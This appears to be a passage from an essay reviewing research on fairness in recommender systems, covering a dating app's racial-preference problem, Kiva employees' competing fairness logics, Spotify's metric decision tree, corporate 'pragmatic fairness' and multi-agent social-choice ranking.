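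The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights made a similar distinction in 2023, after Breeze asked for advice about its algorithm. Breeze suspected that the algorithm was showing dark-skinned users less often, because most users were light-skinned and Breeze believed that people often prefer their own ethnicity. The Institute said that users are free to have such preferences but that Breeze must prevent its algorithm's discriminatory effect. Its decision is advisory, and it did not rule on whether the discrimination was illegal.

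Several participants in the focus groups would have objected to an app that ignored their settings. The woman who kept hearing from men called honouring them "a very basic first step" towards fairness. But her complaint was about gender, and the case for overriding preferences is mostly about race. Showing her to men would do nothing for racial equality. The experience of the man who received a racist message is harder to set aside. An app that overrides a racist user's preferences shows that user more people of other races. The policy is meant to help these people, but some of them may get messages like the one he received.

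Smith and colleagues answer that designers should treat what providers say about fairness as evidence and balance it against whatever else counts as fair in that system. They accept that designing metrics from users' preferences may be less appropriate when an organisation's fairness goals conflict with individual experience. They don't say how to do the balancing. A dating app could sensibly start by respecting the gender settings people have chosen and no longer inferring racial preferences that nobody has stated, neither of which requires it to override anyone.

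## How should a platform choose metrics when its stakeholders disagree?

Kiva's staff hardly need persuading that fairness matters. Wider access to credit is the nonprofit's mission, and by 2022 it had passed on $1.82 billion in loans. Its staff still disagree about what fairness requires. Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Fairness*, interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams about how they apply fairness in their jobs. Burke was among the researchers. (The paper numbers the interviewees P1 to P23 and leaves out two, which suggests 21. But those two were a lender and an employee of a partner organisation, and the paper also quotes a P25, so 23 employees is probably right.)

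### Four ideas of fairness in one organisation

The researchers sorted what they heard into four "fairness logics", meaning principles that guide how people pursue fairness in their work. They took the categories from Western moral philosophy.

Consequence-based fairness aims for the best overall result. Some employees took this to mean recommending the loans that would most improve borrowers' lives. Others wanted to recommend loans that borrowers were likely to repay, so that lenders would lend again.

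Contract-based fairness is about equal opportunity. At Kiva this means helping the borrowers who find it hardest to get finance, for instance by listing them first on the site.

Character-based fairness depends on who is worthy of a loan. Kiva largely leaves that judgment to its lenders, who go by things like the borrower's photo and story. Some are comfortable making it, while others dislike choosing between two people who both need help.

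Duty-based fairness means following the right rules and meeting one's obligations. One employee argued that Kiva is more than a marketplace and can be blamed for what goes unfunded, because it wrote the algorithm and the rules. But this reasoning doesn't determine what the rules should be. One employee felt a duty to avoid perpetuating racism, and another emphasised protecting lenders' money.

Each logic can lead to a different ranking. Putting underfunded loans first serves equal opportunity, while putting popular loans first follows lenders' ideas of who is worthy. Ranking by likely repayment favours lenders, and ranking by impact favours borrowers.

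The researchers found three main tensions. One is between impact and risk, because Kiva's internal research found that many of the loans with the greatest impact are also risky. One employee called this tension a fallacy, arguing that a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again and do more good. A simple calculation partly supports this argument. Suppose a lender starts with $25 and relends whatever comes back until the money has gone out ten times. The loans total about $229 if 98% comes back each time, and about $163 if 90% does. The riskier loans would therefore have to do about 40% more good per dollar to do as much good overall. Kiva already scores loans for impact, so better measurement could narrow this disagreement.

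Equal opportunity also conflicts with lenders' preferences. Some lenders won't fund beauty salons. Many prefer to lend to women, so women on Kiva are more likely than men to get funded, although they have had less access to finance worldwide. Kiva should promote loans to men if it compares funding rates on its own site, but keep promoting loans to women if it compares access to finance worldwide. The formula could be the same in both cases, so Kiva has to decide which population it is trying to be fair within before it calculates anything.

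Equal opportunity can still conflict with keeping Kiva going. Lenders who feel pushed towards risky loans may leave, which would mean less money for everybody. One employee feared that lenders who weren't repaid would feel "betrayed or misled".

On Kiva, local organisations called lending partners have usually paid the borrower before the loan appears on the site. If nobody funds that loan, the person harmed is likely to be someone the partner would have lent to next. A metric that covers only the borrowers on the site would miss that person.

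Smith and colleagues recommend studying how stakeholders understand fairness and where their ideas conflict before choosing metrics. They acknowledge that employees could offer only anecdotes and opinions about how fairness decisions affect lenders and borrowers.

### Finding a metric by answering questions

A company that knows whom it wants to treat fairly still has dozens of metrics to choose from. Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023) worked on this problem at Spotify, where Smith was an intern. For *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems*, they collected 42 papers and kept the 24 that introduced a new metric and made assumptions a large commercial platform could meet. From these they built a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to a category of metrics.

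They then held 15 interviews with Spotify employees who worked on content recommendation. Before the interview, each employee chose a system they knew and thought about harms it might cause. The researchers revised the tree five times as the interviews went on.

Suppose an employee worries that little-known musicians rarely appear near the top of recommendation lists. The employee starts at the top of the tree by identifying whether the people at risk are consumers or providers, and here they are providers. The employee then chooses to compare groups rather than individuals, decides to look at one group at a time, and says that the problem is that the musicians rank low in the lists rather than that they are missing from them.

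The last question is whether the group should hold a particular share of the top places or its songs should rank by how useful they are to listeners. Choosing the share leads to the category "One-Group Rank Proportions", which contains four published metrics.

That last choice can determine whether a list passes or fails. Suppose the employee thinks little-known musicians should have three of the top ten places, but they have only one. The list fails a test based on that share, but it can pass a test based on usefulness if only one of their songs is among the ten most useful to listeners. Creators raised much the same issue when they asked for good work to be visible whoever made it, and an employee could settle it in a few seconds without noticing. The tree also doesn't help the employee justify a share of three places in ten.

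Participants had trouble at almost every decision point. Some couldn't tell whether to measure fairness for consumers or providers, since a harm such as reinforcing stereotypes about a country can affect both. Four said the hardest question was whether a group was missing from lists or ranked too low in them, and three of these didn't understand some of the technical terms. One participant chose the path that mentioned "utility" because they knew the word from business goals and thought it would make it easier to persuade a product manager.

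Four participants found the choice between individuals and groups one of the easiest, yet gave answers that didn't seem to fit the problems they had described. One wanted to compare providers from different countries, which is a comparison of groups, but chose individuals. These confident mistakes are more worrying than confusion, because a confused person will probably ask for help.

The tree caused some of the difficulty because it often forced people to pick one of two options when both applied. Smith and colleagues suggest letting users choose more than one. In her dissertation, Smith concludes that there is often no single correct metric, so guidance should help people weigh the consequences of their choices rather than tell them what to do.

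Participants didn't want to make these choices alone. They hoped for help from product managers, user researchers, business leaders and fairness experts. Smith doesn't list musicians among them. One participant, though, had seen such decisions left to individual engineers in a previous job.

### Good enough for the company

Fairness experts face similar problems. For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Madaio and colleagues, including Burke and Fiesler, interviewed 21 experts in machine learning fairness or recommender systems from companies and universities.

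The experts described three constraints on evaluating fairness in a company. The first is competing interests, since product teams want to release things quickly. One expert had heard a team say it was interested but had no time for three to six months. The second is a lack of power or access. Evaluators often can't choose the definition of fairness, have no demographic data, and can't ask users about unreleased features because the company fears bad publicity. The third is the need for buy-in from executives, who prefer simple metrics and don't want to lose revenue.

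Under these constraints, evaluators "satisfice", a term associated with the economist Herbert Simon. They accept a good-enough option when they lack the time or information to find the best one. Smith and colleagues call the process by which the constraints lead to this kind of result "pragmatic fairness".

One expert gave the example of a guardrail. The company sets the largest drop in viewer engagement it will accept, and the evaluators make the system as fair as they can to the people who post without exceeding that limit.

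Suppose a platform tests three versions of its software, with these results:

| Version | Drop in engagement | Exposure gap between two groups of creators |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 8 points |
| B | 0.4% | 6 points |
| C | 1.0% | 2 points |

If the company won't lose more than 0.5% of engagement, it chooses version B. If it instead set a maximum gap of three points and maximized engagement within that limit, it would choose C. Smith suggests that the second approach might be ideal, but says that business goals usually take priority. The engagement guardrail avoids the arbitrary fairness thresholds that bothered people in the focus groups, but it may be just as arbitrary, and it determines how much unfairness remains.

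The experts also disagreed about how far a metric should reflect what users notice. One suggested looking for differences large enough for users to notice. They might not notice an unfairness score rising from 0.05 to 0.08, but they would notice 0.25. Another objected that feeling fairly treated "is not the same thing as fairness" and is really user satisfaction. A third pointed out that some unfairness appears only in figures for a whole group, so no individual can see it.

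Smith has doubts about relying on providers' perceptions, and calls the creators' complaints about low views a "selfish" conception of fairness. Self-interest is a good reason to check complaints against the platform's data, but the platform should still ask for them, because a self-interested provider can be right.

The experts suggested that companies involve evaluators earlier, talk to users when they can, and name the particular harm they are worried about instead of calling everything "fairness". Two of them proposed citizen panels, in which a random selection of people hear from specialists and then make a decision, such as which of two metrics to use. Smith warns that a company can restrict a panel to narrow questions and leave no room to ask whether the system should exist.

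The easiest remedy is to write down in plain English what a rise in the metric would mean for someone it affects, and then ask how the metric could rise without serving the original goal. This requires no data and hardly any time, and it would probably have exposed the flaw in judging a dating app by average reach, which can improve when a badly served group leaves.

Smith accepts that pragmatic fairness has drawbacks. Some teams wait for complaints on social media, which come after someone has already been harmed. Others can't reach their users, so they use test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, to imagine those users' experiences. She argues that imperfect work is better than none, which is reasonable if the only alternative is to do nothing. But pragmatic fairness is a weak standard because it sets no limit on how unfair a satisfactory result can be.

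### Putting several definitions to a vote

Burke and other colleagues have designed software that can use several fairness definitions at once. In *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2023), each definition has its own software agent. An agent is more likely to influence the next list of recommendations if recent lists have not met its definition and the next user seems open to the items it promotes. A rule resembling a vote then combines the agent's scores with the user's predicted preferences. In one example, a lender's predicted scores are 0.6 for a clothing loan and 0.3 for a health loan, while an agent that promotes health loans gives them 0 and 1. Preferences get 75% of the weight, so the health loan comes first, with 0.475 to the clothing loan's 0.45. With a weight of 80%, the clothing loan would have stayed ahead.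 In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) tested three agents with different definitions on data from 4,005 microlenders. The best method scored above 0.9 out of 1 for overall fairness, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that technical limits don't force a platform to settle on one definition. But somebody still has to choose the definitions, targets and weights, and the researchers call their own choice of metrics "somewhat arbitrary" because they had not finished consulting stakeholders.

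### Numbers to discuss

A team that again included Burke ran workshops at Kiva for *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026). Nine employees from five departments worked in three groups, and each group met for two one-hour sessions. They considered how to be fair in search results for a new lender and in personalised emails to an existing one. In each case, they picked the three most important factors and discussed how prioritising them would affect each stakeholder.

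The researchers interpreted the discussions using organisational justice, a theory first used to study how employers treat employees. It covers how people are treated and how decisions are made, as well as the outcomes.

| Kind of justice | What it concerns at Kiva | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional (treatment) | Respectful portrayal of borrowers and clear information for lenders | Emotion in borrowers' photos; depth of information about loans |
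| Procedural (process) | Consistent, open ways of choosing which loans to show, with some control for lenders | Time left to fund a loan; share of lenders who search rather than rely on recommendations |
| Distributive (outcome) | Who gets funded, and whether people consider the result fair | Risk to the lender against impact on the borrower; feedback on fairness |

Most of the metrics that creators and dating app users designed in 2024 measure outcomes. The Kiva workshops show what such metrics can miss. One employee guessed that lenders would favour a borrower with a large, clear photo of a smiling face, and said this wasn't really fair. Two borrowers could appear equally often and in equally good places but still have unequal chances because only one had a good photo.

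One employee suggested rotating loans, as a farmers' market moves vendors between stalls so that everyone eventually gets a good spot. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what is fair, and preferred to let them choose whether to search for loans themselves or have Kiva select loans for them.

Each group agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion (how many lenders become regular users) and the funding rates of loans close to their deadline or target. Combining indicators into an overall judgement was harder because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others.

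Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues therefore want the indicators to serve as "boundary objects", which different groups can use for their own purposes while still recognising them as the same thing. They don't offer a formula for an overall score. For example, figures might show that loans with poor photos attract less money. Staff who work with borrowers could then explain why good photos are hard to take, and staff who work with lenders could explain which images lenders respond to. The aim is to help the staff decide what to do next even if they don't fully agree.

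The researchers plan to build a dashboard of these indicators for Kiva, so there is no evidence yet on whether the discussions would lead to better decisions. Much would depend on who takes part, and judging by what the 21 experts said, the team responsible for revenue would have more influence in many companies.

No borrowers took part, although they are the providers here. Employees spoke for them, as they had in the 2023 interviews. The researchers explain that they relied on employees because employees will decide what Kiva does next and understand the trade-offs. They add that privacy rules kept them from seeing lenders' details, which made lenders hard to recruit, and that consulting borrowers all over the world would raise practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. They suggest that in future, local partners could help borrowers take part, or people could contribute remotely in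 their own time. They warn that this could give too much influence to the most vocal or available people.

These are understandable reasons, but the borrowers' absence may have affected the results. Lender conversion measures how well Kiva keeps its lenders. Employees argued that keeping lenders also helps borrowers, because returning lenders bring more money. But if those lenders keep choosing the same popular kinds of loan, conversion can rise while other borrowers are no better off. Funding rates for loans near their deadline would show some of this. It is harder for employees to judge whether a photo and a few paragraphs portray a borrower with dignity, and Kiva would have to ask the borrower.
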